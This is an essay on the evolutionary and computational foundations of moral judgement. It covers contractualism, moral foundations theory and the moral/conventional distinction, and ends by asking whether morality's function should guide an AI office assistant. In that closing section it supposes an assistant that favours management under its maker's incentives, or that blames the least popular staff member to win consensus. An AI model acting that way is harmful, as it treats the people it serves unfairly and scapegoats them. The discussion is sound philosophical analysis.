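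Most people would let the baker charge for his bread, and a welfare theorist can explain this by saying that prices give bakers a reason to keep baking. An experiment could exclude that explanation by using a story about a baker who is selling his last loaf and retires tonight. Participants should also judge both what he may do and what it would be best for him to do. If they think that he may charge but that giving the loaf away would be better, their answers partly support each theory.

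In explaining why we care more about some people than others, Levine and colleagues suggest that we might feel stronger obligations to people who have more alternative relationships, because such people have more bargaining power. Suppose the worker has a spare concert ticket and two equally close friends, one popular and the other lonely. If obligations follow bargaining power, he should give it to the popular friend, who could more easily do without him, but if they follow welfare, he should give it to the lonely one, who would gain more from the evening. This relies on intuition rather than data, but it would be surprising if many people thought he owed the ticket to the popular friend.

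Evidence from games with real prizes is more favourable to agreement. In the lottery game that Le Pargneux reviews, participants preferred to compensate the owner of the destroyed ticket. The totals were easy to compare, so the effort of adding them up can't explain this preference, though a rule of paying for damage could. Such experiments are fairly new, and *Contractualist Concerns Shape Moral Decisions and Moral Judgments* notes that empirical research has concentrated on consequences and rules and paid little attention to agreement.

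Another way to test which goal people's shortcuts approximate is to make thinking easier, which should move their judgements closer to that goal. For the middle drawer in the table, researchers could tell participants the gain, the loss and the owner's answer instead of leaving them to work these out. More participants should then let the worker take the bar if the goal is welfare, or tell him to leave it if the goal is agreement.

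Existing experiments of this kind mostly use trolley cases. When participants have to do a second task at the same time, they become slower to approve of sacrificing one person to save several, or approve less often. This result doesn't distinguish welfare from agreement as the goal, because people making an agreement beforehand would also favour saving the larger group. More thought should therefore move participants in the same direction on either theory. The granola bar is a better test because the owner's refusal and the greater total welfare support different answers.

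Easier thinking might also make little difference, as Kardos's objection suggests. If participants still forbade the worker to take the bar after the owner had agreed and the welfare calculation had favoured letting him take it, the result would count against both theories.

### Those who cannot bargain

Lloyd argues that Levine and colleagues understate how many ordinary judgements their theory can't easily explain, and gives animals and future generations as examples. Most people think we can wrong a dog by kicking it, or people born in 300 years by burying nuclear waste today, even though neither can negotiate with us.

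Levine and colleagues accept that some duties, such as the duty to look after one's own children, lie outside their theory. For strangers who have nothing to bargain with, such as the distant victims of a disaster, they suggest three possible explanations. People may extend an agreement by habit, like a shopkeeper who treats a tourist as politely as his regular customers. They may be generous to those who can't repay them because it impresses those who can. Or they may imagine an agreement made behind a "veil of ignorance", Rawls's term for a situation where nobody knows which position they will occupy.

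All three could apply to animals and future people, but each has a problem. If concern for animals is an overextended habit, it is a kind of mistake, and we would expect people to become less concerned when they have time to notice that animals will never reciprocate. But some people give up meat because they have thought about it. Reputation could explain why kindness to animals evolved and why onlookers approve of it, but it does not identify an agreement that the judgement could approximate.

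The veil of ignorance is more promising, but it brings agreement much closer to welfare. Suppose a policy would give each of 100 living people 1 unit of welfare and take 1 unit from each of 1,000 people in the future. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 1,100 would judge the policy by its effect on their average welfare. She would expect to lose about 0.8 units, so she would reject it. The economist John Harsanyi used this kind of reasoning in the 1950s to argue for a form of utilitarianism. Rawls thought that people behind the veil would protect the worst-off instead, so the two goals can still differ, but the veil makes them much harder to distinguish. The veil also requires a list of who is behind it, which is hard to draw up because our choices affect who will be born and because the idea of agreement doesn't determine whether to include animals such as dogs.

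Levine and colleagues also allow that people's interests include concern for others, so the living might agree to protect their descendants and pets. Whether harming them is wrong would then depend on whether anybody cares about them. Researchers could test this by describing to participants a society in which everyone enjoys watching dogs suffer and nobody objects. If participants still condemn the practice, they are not working out what its members would agree to.

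Agreement theories explain too little of our concern for those who can't bargain, whereas an impartial sum of welfare predicts too much. A pig can suffer a great deal, and future people may greatly outnumber the living, so the sum gives pigs and future people far more importance than most people do. A welfare theorist can give them lower weights, but then needs to explain those weights.

### Disapproval in spite of consent

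Observers sometimes condemn a deal that everyone involved has freely accepted. Exploitation is the usual example, but some deals have no obvious weak party. Suppose a well-paid man accepts $5,000 to crawl around a stranger's party in a dog collar. Both are pleased with the arrangement and would do it again. If moral judgement approximates what the affected parties would agree to, observers should not object, but many people would find something wrong with the deal.

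Some commentators on resource-rational contractualism suggest that observers calculate the costs and benefits themselves or give priority to moral norms. They add that either explanation needs more work before it fits a theory of resource rationality. People usually follow a norm to avoid having to find out what the parties want, but here the story states that both parties want the deal, so ignoring their consent saves no effort. An observer who does his own calculation has to believe that he knows the man's interests better than the man does. The welfare theory has the same problem, because the deal also seems to raise total welfare.

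Levine and colleagues have two responses. The first is that the logic of bargaining assumes people can walk away from a deal, and they leave cases where people can't to later research. That may help with exploitation but not with the man at the party. The second concerns who takes part in the bargain, since the relevant agreement may be a rule for the whole society. Suppose ten window cleaners compete for work, and one offers a lower price if he can work without a safety harness. He and his customer are both happy. But the other nine will have to do the same to get any work, which will leave all ten in more danger and none with an advantage. The cleaners would therefore agree to forbid the deal, even though each might be tempted by it.

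This explains labour laws well. It predicts that people will disapprove of a voluntary deal more strongly when it puts pressure on others to make similar deals. It covers the dog collar only if other people would feel obliged to crawl, but most people would probably disapprove even if nobody else felt obliged to.

Stanford and Poulin object that people experience moral norms as imposed from outside. Levine and colleagues' account of rules can explain part of this experience, because each generation inherits rules it did not negotiate. A binding agreement also limits what a person may do later, because no party can withdraw from it unilaterally. Stored values like those in Cushman's model would add a feeling of "no" with no reason attached. But they would feel the same if they had come from a record of harm, so the feeling is weak evidence about the goal that moral judgements approximate.

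A more serious problem for the agreement view is that some duties remain even if people agree to cancel them. A welfare theorist can explain this more easily, since a vote won't make torture hurt any less. But many people also think torture would be wrong even if it did slightly more good than harm, and to explain that, the welfare theorist has to appeal to shortcuts again.

### Could anything count against agreement?

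Critics also ask whether any evidence could show resource-rational contractualism to be false. Levine and colleagues use "contractualist" broadly, to cover both bargains based on power and agreements between equals. If observers favour the stronger party, they may be imagining a bargain. If they treat both parties equally, they may be imagining an agreement behind a veil of ignorance, or following a rule that everyone would accept. If they do neither, the case may be outside the theory's scope, or the reasoning may have taken them too much effort. Each explanation is reasonable in some cases, but together they can fit almost any judgement.

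Levine and colleagues defend their theory by saying they never claimed to explain all of morality. They exclude many victimless wrongs, the duty to one's children, and virtues such as fortitude that need not concern other people. Mullen and Bauman see the theory as narrower still, arguing that it is mainly about fairness and that a complete theory would also have to cover loyalty and purity. Such limits probably make the theory more accurate, but they make it easier to test only if theorists set them before seeing the results.

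Some of its predictions could fail. Levine and colleagues use the COVID pandemic as an example, but Fu and Mei argue in *Moral flexibility without mutual benefits* that moral change then led to persistent disagreement instead of consensus. They blame social identity, emotional reactions, and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. This counts against the claim that renegotiation reliably ends in arrangements that benefit everyone. It counts less against the claim that each person was trying to work out what others would accept, since people who disagree about whether masks work will imagine different agreements. Levine and colleagues observe that people can't trade beliefs as they trade goods. A person may agree to act as if masks work, but can't simply agree to believe it.

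Levine and colleagues have begun to revise the theory in *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*. The most useful change would be to specify, for a given case, who takes part in the imagined agreement, what they know about their own positions, and how much effort it takes to imagine it. In the granola bar case, the verdict can depend on who takes part. If the agreement is only between the worker and his colleague, her private permission should be enough for him to take one. If it includes the whole office, her permission may not be enough, because his co-workers might prefer a rule that keeps people out of each other's desks.

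## Whether morality has one function, several or none

Theories based on agreement or partner choice leave out some of what people call moral, such as many victimless wrongs and the duties of parents. The judgements we call moral may therefore not all serve one purpose.

Researchers take three positions on whether morality has one function, several or none. The unity view holds that a single function unites moral judgements, even if the brain produces them in different ways. The plural view holds that "morality" is a name for several systems, each of which evolved to do something different. The third view is that moral judgement as such has no evolved function. It might be a by-product of abilities that natural selection favoured for other reasons, as reading is, or a cultural invention that some societies have made and others haven't.

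The unity view and the plural view can be hard to tell apart, because theorists who describe functions more generally count fewer of them. Curry and colleagues list seven problems with seven kinds of solution, but describe all of them as cooperation.

### Motorcycles and sailboats

If moral judgements form a single kind, it is probably not because they share special brain mechanisms. In *Can We Understand Moral Thinking without Understanding Thinking?*, Greene (2018) reports that, as far as anyone can tell, nothing in the brain is specifically for moral thinking. When people make moral judgements, their brains represent the values of the options, apply explicit rules, and keep track of who did what to whom and with what intent. The same neural pathways do the same things in non-moral thinking, such as weighing a risk against a reward.

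Greene thinks morality can be one kind of thing even if moral judgements work in different ways. A motorcycle works more like a lawn mower than like a sailboat, but motorcycles and sailboats are both vehicles because of what they do. Greene suggests that moral thinking may likewise be one kind because it enables "otherwise selfish individuals to reap the benefits of social existence".

The analogy shows that moral judgements could share a function without sharing mechanisms, but it doesn't show that they do. The function Greene proposes is also very broad. Money, traffic lights and a common language all help selfish individuals benefit from living together, but they aren't moral judgements.

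A further difficulty arises if the function is supposed to have evolved. Vehicles have a common purpose because people build them to carry things. If moral thinking runs on general-purpose machinery, natural selection presumably favoured that machinery for its general usefulness, and moral thinking is one of the uses people have found for it. Similarly, a man who crosses a lake on a floating door is using it as a vehicle, although it wasn't made to be one. Greene's evidence about the brain therefore fits the by-product view at least as well as it fits an evolved function for morality as a whole.

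### Four foundations, or five, or six

The best-known version of the plural view is moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt developed with several colleagues. It holds that moral concerns rest on five foundations: care (or avoiding harm), fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (also called sanctity). In *Understanding the adaptive functions of morality from a cognitive psychological perspective*, Dungan and Young explain that each foundation is supposed to have evolved to meet a particular need. Concern about harm helped people care for vulnerable offspring, concern about authority helped them get by in dominance hierarchies, and concern about purity helped them avoid pathogens and parasites.

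Dungan and Young credit moral foundations theory with drawing attention to moral concerns that psychologists had neglected, but they doubt its way of deciding what counts as a foundation. The theory began with four foundations, and its proponents added a fifth by making loyalty separate. They later considered a sixth, liberty, because the moral attitudes of libertarians did not fit the existing five. Nobody had found a new adaptive problem or mental process. If a distinctive set of opinions is enough to justify a foundation, modesty and hard work could each have one, and the list might grow without limit.

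Statistical studies don't settle the number either. Researchers using the theory's questionnaire look for groups of questions whose answers are correlated. Some find five groups, but others find only two, an "individualizing" group that covers care and fairness and a "binding" group that covers loyalty, authority and purity. Even if people who care about loyalty also tend to care about authority, that would not show that the two have the same function, because traits that do different things can be correlated, as height and foot size are.

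Dungan and Young propose looking instead for differences in how people reach their judgements. If two foundations are separate systems, the same fact about a case might affect judgements involving one but not the other.

### Breaking a rule by accident

Suppose the hungry worker opens the wrong drawer and eats a granola bar that he thinks is his own. It belongs to his colleague and contains a fat that his religion forbids. Most people would readily excuse the accidental theft. But the worker may feel polluted by the fat and in need of cleansing, even though he did not know it was there.

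Dungan and Young review experiments that support the same conclusion. Participants saw a bigger moral difference between intentional and accidental harms than between intentional and accidental violations of purity. To illustrate with invented ratings, suppose people rate a deliberate harm 6 out of 7 for wrongness and an accidental one 2, but a deliberate impurity 6 and an accidental one 4. Intention then adds four points for harm and two for impurity. Other studies found that anger at harmful acts depends on whether they were deliberate, whereas disgust at impure acts does not. Brain regions that people use to think about beliefs and intentions were also more active when participants judged harms than when they judged violations of purity.

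Dungan and Young suggest that norms against harm limit what we do to others, while purity norms help us protect ourselves. We need to know what other people intend towards us, but a contaminated person has to get clean whether or not the contamination was intended. Dungan and Young's laboratory tested this by varying whether an act was directed at oneself or at somebody else. Participants tended to judge cutting oneself, or splashing urine on oneself, as impure, and doing either to somebody else as harmful. Intention also made less difference to their judgements when the act was directed at oneself. Participants thought harmful acts were worse than impure ones when done to others, but impure acts were worse when done to themselves. The experiments had not yet appeared in a journal when Dungan and Young described them.

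If the results hold up, they are a problem for moral foundations theory as well as for the view that morality is unified. Cutting oneself does physical harm, so a theory that sorts acts by content should class it as harm. The boundary seems instead to fall between acts that affect oneself and acts that affect others.

The results also don't show that there are two functions, because a single function can require people to give intention more weight in some cases than in others. If moral judgement helps people to choose partners, an accidental injury should count for little, since it reveals no ill will. But somebody who has touched a diseased carcass is a risky companion whether or not he meant to touch it. So partner choice could explain why intention matters less for purity than for harm.

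Another of the laboratory's findings is harder to explain this way. Participants judged harms more leniently when a member of their own group committed them, but judged impurity more harshly. Dungan and Young had predicted the harshness, because impure people nearby are a threat to oneself. If people were assessing possible partners, they should be strict about both, since they deal mostly with members of their own group. Group loyalty might explain the leniency about harm, but that adds a second motive, which is roughly the plural view.

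Some findings seem to support either side, depending on how one describes them. DeScioli and colleagues found that people judged omissions more leniently than actions for every offence they tested, which suggests a common way of judging. Dungan and Young cite the same research as evidence that the effect is weaker for purity, which suggests a difference. Both can be true, because an effect can occur for every offence and still be weaker for some.

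### Five principles in one game

The economists Avataneo, Norman and Persico (2025), in *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations*, ask whether evolution would preserve all five foundations. They study games in which two players each choose one of two actions. The payoffs determine how many descendants each player leaves, but a player with a moral principle chooses as if particular outcomes carried an extra reward.

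In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The table shows what each principle rewards.

| Principle | What it rewards | What that means in this game |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Making the other player better off | Cooperate, whatever the other does |
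| Fairness | The most equal result | Do what the other does |
| Loyalty | Helping a player who chooses the action that is best if both take it, and hurting one who does not | Do what the other does |
| Authority | Coming out ahead of the other player | Defect, whatever the other does |
| Sanctity | Choosing the action that is best if both take it | Cooperate, whatever the other does |

A principle is stable if those who hold it leave at least as many descendants, on average, as a small group of newcomers with any other preferences. Suppose moral players get a reward only for cooperating with a cooperator. Stability then depends on the size of that reward. If it is 1, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 4 to a moral player and defecting is worth 5, so moral players will all defect. If it is 3, they will cooperate with each other, but newcomers can exploit them. Against a newcomer who cooperates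 60% of the time, a moral player values cooperating at 0.6 × 6, or 3.6, and defecting at 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1, or 3.4. She therefore cooperates, and the newcomer earns 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5, or 3.8, while moral players earn only 3 from each other. Only a reward of exactly 2 lets moral players cooperate with one another and still defect against someone who might take advantage of them.

Every principle except authority can be stable in this game, and all five are stable in games where each player does best by matching the other. Avataneo and colleagues also prove that the five together can produce almost every stable set of preferences in almost every game of this size. A smaller set would do, though, because in nearly all the games that have stable preferences, those preferences reward either cooperating unconditionally or cooperating only with a cooperator. Sanctity and fairness can supply both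 patterns, and so can care and loyalty. Teaching fairness alone or loyalty alone would be enough to provide one stable principle for each game and all the benefits that stable principles can bring.

This shows that several moral principles can survive side by side in one population, which earlier models of this type had not allowed. It doesn't show that people have only two foundations, since natural selection doesn't particularly favour the shortest list. The model also contains no infants, hierarchies or parasites, so it cannot test the claim that the foundations evolved to solve separate problems. All five principles face the same test of whether their holders lose out to newcomers. As Avataneo and colleagues point out, a principle can pass this test without doing any good.

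The principles are also defined more narrowly than their names suggest. Authority is defined as a preference for being ahead, which Avataneo and colleagues acknowledge leaves out deference. They define sanctity as doing the right thing for the community however much one must sacrifice, because concern about cleanliness originally stopped people from spreading disease to others. Dungan and Young, by contrast, think purity norms protect the self. The model may be right about selflessness, but it does little to explain why a worker would feel polluted by a forbidden fat.

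Another important assumption is that players can see each other's principles. Avataneo and colleagues cite evidence that people are fairly good at judging a stranger's character. But when they let players occasionally fail to see each other's principles, no preferences are stable in the prisoner's dilemma in one of their two versions. The prisoner's dilemma is one of the few games in which a moral principle can improve on what selfish players would achieve.

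### Does everyone have a category of the moral?

Unity and plurality theorists both assume that there is a definite class of moral judgements to explain. Stich (2019) argues in *The Quest for the Boundaries of Morality* that we can't evaluate claims about the function or evolution of moral judgements until we know which judgements count as moral. Philosophers spent decades from the 1950s trying to say what distinguishes moral rules from rules of etiquette, religion or prudence, and agreed on almost nothing. One of their test cases was the Navajo code of conduct, which the philosopher John Ladd had described in 1957 as largely egoistic. If a code has to show concern for others to count as a morality, the Navajo code as Ladd described it may not qualify.

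The psychologist Elliot Turiel thought children's judgements could settle where the boundary between morality and convention lies. He and his colleagues asked children whether an act would still be wrong without a rule against it, and whether it would be wrong somewhere else. Before age four, most children treat hitting another child as wrong regardless of rules or place, but wearing pyjamas to school as wrong only where there is a rule against it. They cite harm to explain why hitting is wrong, and expectations or authority to explain why wearing pyjamas is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes how some philosophers have used these results to argue that moral judgement is a natural kind, like gold, whose typical features occur together for some underlying reason.

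Critics first argued that the distinction doesn't hold in other cultures. Richard Shweder and his colleagues found that orthodox Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar thought it seriously wrong for a son to eat chicken the day after his father's death, and seemed to regard this as a moral matter. Turiel and his colleagues replied that these Hindus believed the meal would stop the father's soul from reaching salvation, so for them it was harmful. Haidt therefore asked people in Brazil and the United States about acts such as a family eating its dead dog, including whether anyone was hurt. Poorer participants were more likely than richer ones to treat such acts as moral wrongs, and this difference was larger than those between cities.

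These studies show that people put different things in the moral category, but two people can share a category and still disagree about what belongs in it. A more serious problem for Turiel would be evidence that the typical features do not always occur together. *Delineating the Moral Domain* (Machery, 2012) describes an experiment by Daniel Kelly and colleagues in which participants read about a ship's officer giving a drunken sailor five lashes, either 300 years ago, when this was legal and widely accepted, or in 2004. Participants judged some harmful acts of this kind to be worse now than in the past, and thought that their badness depended on whether somebody in authority had allowed them.

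Paulo Sousa and colleagues repeated the study and asked participants to explain their answers. Around 15 to 20% treated some harmful acts, such as torturing suspected terrorists, as wrong only in some places or only without permission, and about half accepted harming soldiers in training if their superiors authorised it. Sousa's group thought these results did little to weaken Turiel's account, since participants often mentioned consent or the good the act might do. Machery answers that Turiel predicted such acts would seem wrong everywhere, whether or not they were useful. Machery is right about the prediction, but most participants judged torture as Turiel expected, and a natural kind can have exceptions. The encyclopedia describes the question as open.

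### What evolved may be norms in general

In *Evolution of Morality*, Machery and Mallon distinguish three versions of the claim that morality evolved. They find two of them fairly well supported but think the strongest, the one philosophers care about, has no empirical support. A later article, also titled *Evolution of Morality* (2016), explains this difference in support. The evidence favours an evolved capacity for norms in general, meaning shared rules about how to behave, but does not show that natural selection favoured moral judgement as a special kind of normative judgement.

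An evolved capacity for norms could underlie etiquette, ritual and the treatment of strangers, while only some societies came to set certain norms apart as moral. Similarly, people may well have an evolved liking for sweet food, but serving dessert as a separate course after dinner is a custom with a particular history. Machery's chapter in the *Atlas of Moral Psychology* is titled "Morality: A Historical Invention".

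This view has consequences for philosophers who argue that we should distrust our moral beliefs because evolution, rather than moral truth, explains them. If norms in general evolved but morality in particular did not, the same argument would threaten every kind of norm, including the norms of evidence it relies on.

Even the capacity for norms may owe less to genes than this suggests. According to Heyes (2023), many anthropologists, biologists and economists who study human evolution believe that genetic evolution specialised part of the mind for handling social rules. But general learning could explain much of the same behaviour, since children grow up surrounded by people who correct them.

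The claim that morality is a local invention would be hard to defend if people in very different societies, with little influence on one another, picked out the same class of norms from an early age and treated them in the same special way. The comparison would have to include adult wrongs like slavery and torture as well as playground ones. Machery, Stich and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich have designed a questionnaire to test this. It presents 20 opinions from various cultures, such as that fair-skinned people should use sunscreen on the beach, and asks participants whether they agree and whether their own judgement is moral or of some other kind. This lets people draw the boundary themselves, but it depends on translating the word "moral", and people might treat some norms as special without having a word for them. Researchers should therefore also ask whether people would punish a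 violation or accept a change in the rule.

Even if people everywhere distinguish moral rules from conventions, moral judgement could still be a by-product. Turiel thinks children work out the distinction from experience, because they can see that hitting hurts. All children could learn this, as they all learn that dropped things fall, without a system that evolved for the purpose. Better evidence against the by-product view would be an injury or disorder that left people able to follow etiquette and the rules of games but unable to make moral judgements. Some people with psychopathy are unusually willing to violate norms of harm and fairness, but Dungan and Young report that their support for loyalty, authority and purity is relatively intact. That looks more like damage to one part of morality than the loss of a single moral faculty.

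### One standard, several, or none

Whether morality has one function, several or none affects what a computational-level account has to specify. Suppose a worker is about to faint, and the only granola bar in the office contains a fat that his religion forbids.

If morality has one function, a single standard should determine whether someone may eat a forbidden food. But the function Greene proposes is too general to give an answer. A theorist who thinks morality has one function needs a more definite standard, such as what everyone affected would agree to, and must then show that judgements about forbidden food also approximate it. If they don't, the theorist can call them errors, but each kind of judgement a theory classes as an error weakens the case that it has found what moral judgement is for.

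On the plural view, care favours eating the bar and purity forbids it, and each verdict may be correct by the standard of its own system. The account then needs several standards and a rule for conflicts between them. Guzmán and colleagues' trade-off study measured only the weights people actually use, so it doesn't supply such a rule. If the rule itself evolved, it presumably settles conflicts in whichever way left the most descendants, but the worker wants to know which verdict is right. Religious traditions often state such a rule explicitly. Jewish and Islamic law, for instance, both allow forbidden food when someone's life is in danger.

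If moral judgement has no evolved function, evolution supplies no standard for it, but a computational-level account would still be possible, as it is for a cash register. A researcher could ask what people in a particular society rely on moral judgement to do, much as Marr asked what shoppers expect of a bill. In an office where everyone shares the worker's religion, people might rely on it to help one another keep the religion's food rules, among other things. In a mixed office, they might rely on it only to keep people out of each other's desks. The two offices would then need different specifications, even if their members had the same evolved minds.

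## Whether the function of human morality should be the goal of an artificial one

Suppose an office installs an artificial assistant that controls the locks on people's desks and settles small disputes among the staff. A hungry worker asks it to open an absent colleague's drawer so that he can take a granola bar. The assistant's designers have to decide what its answer should aim at, and they might argue like this:

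1. Human morality serves some function F.
2. An artificial system that takes part in moral life should serve whatever function morality serves.
3. So F should be the system's goal.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but both premises are doubtful. The first assumes that moral judgement still has a function today, and researchers disagree about what that function is. The second assumes that morality ought to serve whatever function it has, and that this is as true for machines as for people.

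### Ethics as a technology

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argues in *The Ethical Project* (2011) that we can judge ethics by how well it fulfils its functions. His argument is a good attempt to get from what morality does to what it should do, though he is not writing about machines.

Kitcher (2012) thinks the original function of ethics was to remedy altruism failures, his term for failures to respond to other people's wishes. *Précis of The Ethical Project* begins with ancestors who lived much as chimpanzees and bonobos do. They were capable of psychological altruism, which means adjusting one's own wishes and feelings to those one perceives in others, without expecting a reward. This allowed them to live together, but they often ignored one another's wishes when tempted. Making peace afterwards took a lot of time and kept groups small. Eventually people learned to stop themselves with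 commands such as "Don't do that!", and to agree on rules. The earliest rules probably told them to share and not to start fights.

Kitcher admits that parts of this history show only how things could have happened. Braddock and Rosenberg (2012) suggest that ethics instead began as a solution to other problems, which our ancestors had to solve much earlier. In *Afterthoughts. Reply to Comments*, Kitcher (2012) replies that altruism failures were part of those problems too, because they limited how well people could work together.

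Kitcher compares ethics to transport. Engineers can make travel faster or safer without knowing what perfect transport would be, and people can likewise improve ethics by solving problems. Technologies also acquire new functions. Motor vehicles created a need for traffic signals and driving tests, and rules about sharing led people to divide their labour, which made new kinds of life possible. Helping people develop their talents became another function of ethics. This function can conflict with the original one, because a society that concentrates on its most talented members may ignore what everyone else wants.

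On this view, moral progress is not the discovery of moral facts. Kitcher's example is John Woolman, an eighteenth-century Quaker whose employer asked him to draw up a contract for the sale of an enslaved woman. Woolman wrote it but felt uneasy. Unlike Röntgen when he discovered X-rays, Woolman had not observed something others had missed. He spent years discussing slavery with people who disagreed with him, and the movement that grew out of such discussions eventually persuaded others that ignoring the wishes of slaves was an altruism failure.

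Critics accuse Kitcher of deriving an "ought" from an "is". Kitcher replies that nobody starts with facts alone, because we inherit moral commitments along with our factual beliefs. The question is how to revise them when we learn something new. If the functions of ethics don't conflict, learning how to fulfil one of them better is ordinary practical knowledge. If they do, the people affected have to decide together how much weight to give each. Kitcher would emphasise the original function and extend it to all of humanity, but he offers this only as a proposal for discussion.

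This reply makes Kitcher's view more plausible but less useful to the designers. They can't simply look up the original function and build it into the assistant, because the staff would still have to agree that this function should take priority.

### Polar bears in the Amazon

In *The function of morality*, Smyth (2016) questions whether morality's ancient function tells us much about its present one. A polar bear's white fur is camouflage in the snow. If somebody moved polar bears to the Amazon, and their descendants were still white after a thousand generations, camouflage could not be the reason. Smyth concludes that we can infer a trait's present function from its origins only if the conditions that made it useful still hold.

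Most of the conditions described in evolutionary accounts of morality no longer hold. These accounts typically assume bands of 50 to 150 people who meet repeatedly and depend on cooperation to survive. In one of Kitcher's models, altruists refuse to deal with anybody who has cheated them. A cheat who finds a new victim every week would run out of victims in less than a year in a band of 50, but it would take him more than 19,000 years in a city of a million.

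Smyth makes a similar objection to the philosopher Richard Joyce, who thinks moral judgement helped our ancestors by stopping them from giving up large future benefits for small immediate ones. Smyth replies that modern societies are so rich and secure that selfish or short-sighted behaviour seldom threatens them, and may even help their economies grow. This seems too optimistic about problems such as overfishing, but Smyth doesn't need it to be true everywhere. He claims only that ancient history is weak evidence of what morality does now, not that morality has lost its original function.

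Smyth recommends looking at recent history instead, but this could make matters worse for the designers. He cites research by Timothy Ryan in which politicians who rejected compromise in moral terms were more likely to win elections. If that is partly why moral language persists in politics, one of its present functions may be to keep disagreements going, which nobody would want an office assistant to do.

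Joyce himself, however, treats the evolutionary origins of morality as a reason to doubt our moral beliefs. According to Adams (2007), in *Review of Richard Joyce, The Evolution of Morality*, Joyce thinks evolution led people to experience moral demands as binding whatever their own aims, because this strengthened their motivation and helped them coordinate. These benefits did not depend on whether the demands were really binding, whereas counting helps two people divide six fish only because six really is twice three. If Joyce is right, the function of morality explains why its demands feel compelling but gives neither people nor machines a reason to obey them.

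### Keeping the peace without being fair

In *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical*, Buchanan (2012) asks whether the original function of ethics was to remedy altruism failures or to avoid the trouble they cause. Kitcher thinks early groups needed every adult's cooperation, so they could avoid trouble only by attending to what everyone wanted. In an unequal society, rulers can instead frighten people into keeping quiet. Kitcher says this treats the symptoms and not the disease. But if ethics arose to prevent conflict, Buchanan asks, why doesn't successful repression count as ethics? And if its function is to respond to everyone's wishes for its own sake, Kitcher seems to have assumed a moral commitment from the start.

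Kitcher argues that the function of ethics is to remedy our limited altruism, and that people in the Palaeolithic could not do this without considering the whole group. This explains how ethics could have begun without a prior commitment to equality, but not why its function would stay the same once some people could safely ignore others.

The philosopher Michael Smith makes a related objection in *Function and Truth in Ethics*, where he thinks Kitcher's account implies that ethics should remedy only those altruism failures that interfere with cooperation. People already ignore a great deal of animal pain without cooperating any less, so ethics would give them little reason to relieve it. Men would have to treat women as equals only as far as they needed women's cooperation. Smith adds that a widespread belief in full equality could slow reform if it led women to expect changes that men had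 no intention of making.

The assistant could treat people in the office in the same way. Suppose a night cleaner says nothing when food disappears from his locker, because he is afraid of losing his job, while a manager whose food disappears shouts at everyone. An assistant that aimed only to preserve cooperation would guard the manager's food and open the cleaner's locker to anyone who was hungry.

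### A different machine for each function

Even a well-established evolved function may be a bad goal. If generosity within groups spread because generous groups drove out their neighbours, then driving out neighbours would be part of its evolved function. We can value the generosity without wanting to build a machine that aims to drive out neighbouring groups.

The designers would also build a different assistant under each theory. Suppose, as before, that the worker would gain 6 from the granola bar and his colleague would lose 4.

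| Goal of the assistant | What it does about the drawer |
|---|---|
| Prevent fights over possessions | Keeps it shut if she would fight over a granola bar |
| Maximise the Nash product | Opens it and makes him do her a favour worth 5 |
| Maximise total welfare | Opens it and charges him nothing |
| Follow what the whole office would agree to | Opens it only if everyone would accept a rule that allowed this |
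| Get bystanders to take the same side | Gives whichever answer the office will unite behind |

The side-taking assistant would be particularly strange. After a quarrel, it would succeed if it sent everyone the same verdict and they all accepted it. It could avoid both a feud and a permanent bully by tossing a fair coin, without finding out who had done what. If the staff rejected a coin toss, it would look for a verdict they would accept, and might blame whoever was least popular. In DeScioli's theory, bystanders judge conduct because they need a shared signal, which a machine that everyone consulted could provide without any morality. In Woolman's time, such a machine might well have told everyone to side against him, because most people around him accepted slavery.

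An assistant that maximised the Nash product would give more weight to what each person stood to gain, but it would also reward people for improving their bargaining position. If two colleagues earned $100 from a joint project, one of them could raise her share from $50 to $70 by getting an outside offer of $40. She would therefore gain by spending $15 to get an offer she never meant to accept. She would end up with $55 instead of $50, but the colleagues' combined total would fall to $85. People already seek such offers in ordinary negotiations, but a machine that always applied the formula would make the tactic reliable.

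### A judge with nothing at stake

Even if we knew the function of human morality and approved of it, that function might not suit an artificial system. Partner choice makes people fair because those they treat badly can leave. But when an employer provides an AI assistant to its staff, the staff can't easily choose another one, though the employer can. If the assistant's maker wants to protect its own reputation, the maker will mainly want to please the employer. The same kind of pressure that made people fair to their partners could make the assistant favour management.

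The bargaining theory has another problem, because the assistant may have no outside option. If it were a party to the bargain, its designers would have to specify what it would get if the bargain failed, and there may be no sensible answer. More often, it will decide between other people, including some who have nothing to bargain with. Suppose a system allocates kidneys, and one patient brings a willing donor whose kidney suits somebody else. Another patient, who is just as ill, has no donor. A system that allocated kidneys by bargaining power would leave out the second patient, because he has nothing to offer the others in return for a kidney.

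The function Kitcher gives morality may not apply to such a system either. He says in his replies that there would be no ethical project for "fully self-sufficient angels". He is thinking of people who no longer needed one another, but the point is also relevant to an assistant that never gets hungry. Without wishes that compete with other people's, it has no limited altruism to overcome.

The best defence of the designers' argument is that the function of moral judgement belongs to the practice as a whole, not to each participant. A traffic light doesn't travel, but it is good only if it helps people who do. Similarly, the staff rely on moral judgement to keep their food safe and settle quarrels. An assistant that ignored this could do a lot of damage, even if it had no reputation or wishes of its own.

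This defence deals with the differences between people and machines, but it also changes the argument. A traffic light should help people travel safely because their safety matters, whatever the history of roads. Similarly, the designers would have to show that the staff had good reason to want F, and F's evolutionary history would not be enough to show this. They would also have to consider people who don't share the main users' purposes, just as a traffic light has to stop traffic for pedestrians as well as serve drivers.

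### Adjusting principles and judgements to each other

Designers don't have to begin with a function. In *Computational ethics*, Awad, Levine and colleagues suggest adapting reflective equilibrium, a philosophical method in which a person compares general moral principles with judgements about particular cases. When they conflict, she revises one or the other until they fit together. Rawls took the idea from the philosopher Nelson Goodman and made it well known in ethics.

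In the computational version, researchers write the principles as formulas or code and measure the judgements of representative samples of experts and the public. They then test the principles on real and invented cases. Awad and colleagues use the allocation of kidneys as an example. A program might aim for as many transplants as possible, but several ways of matching donors to patients could reach that number while saving different people. Suppose the designers break ties in favour of patients with better general health. When they test the program, they might find that it disadvantages poorer patients, who are more likely to have other illnesses. They would then revise the principle and test it again.

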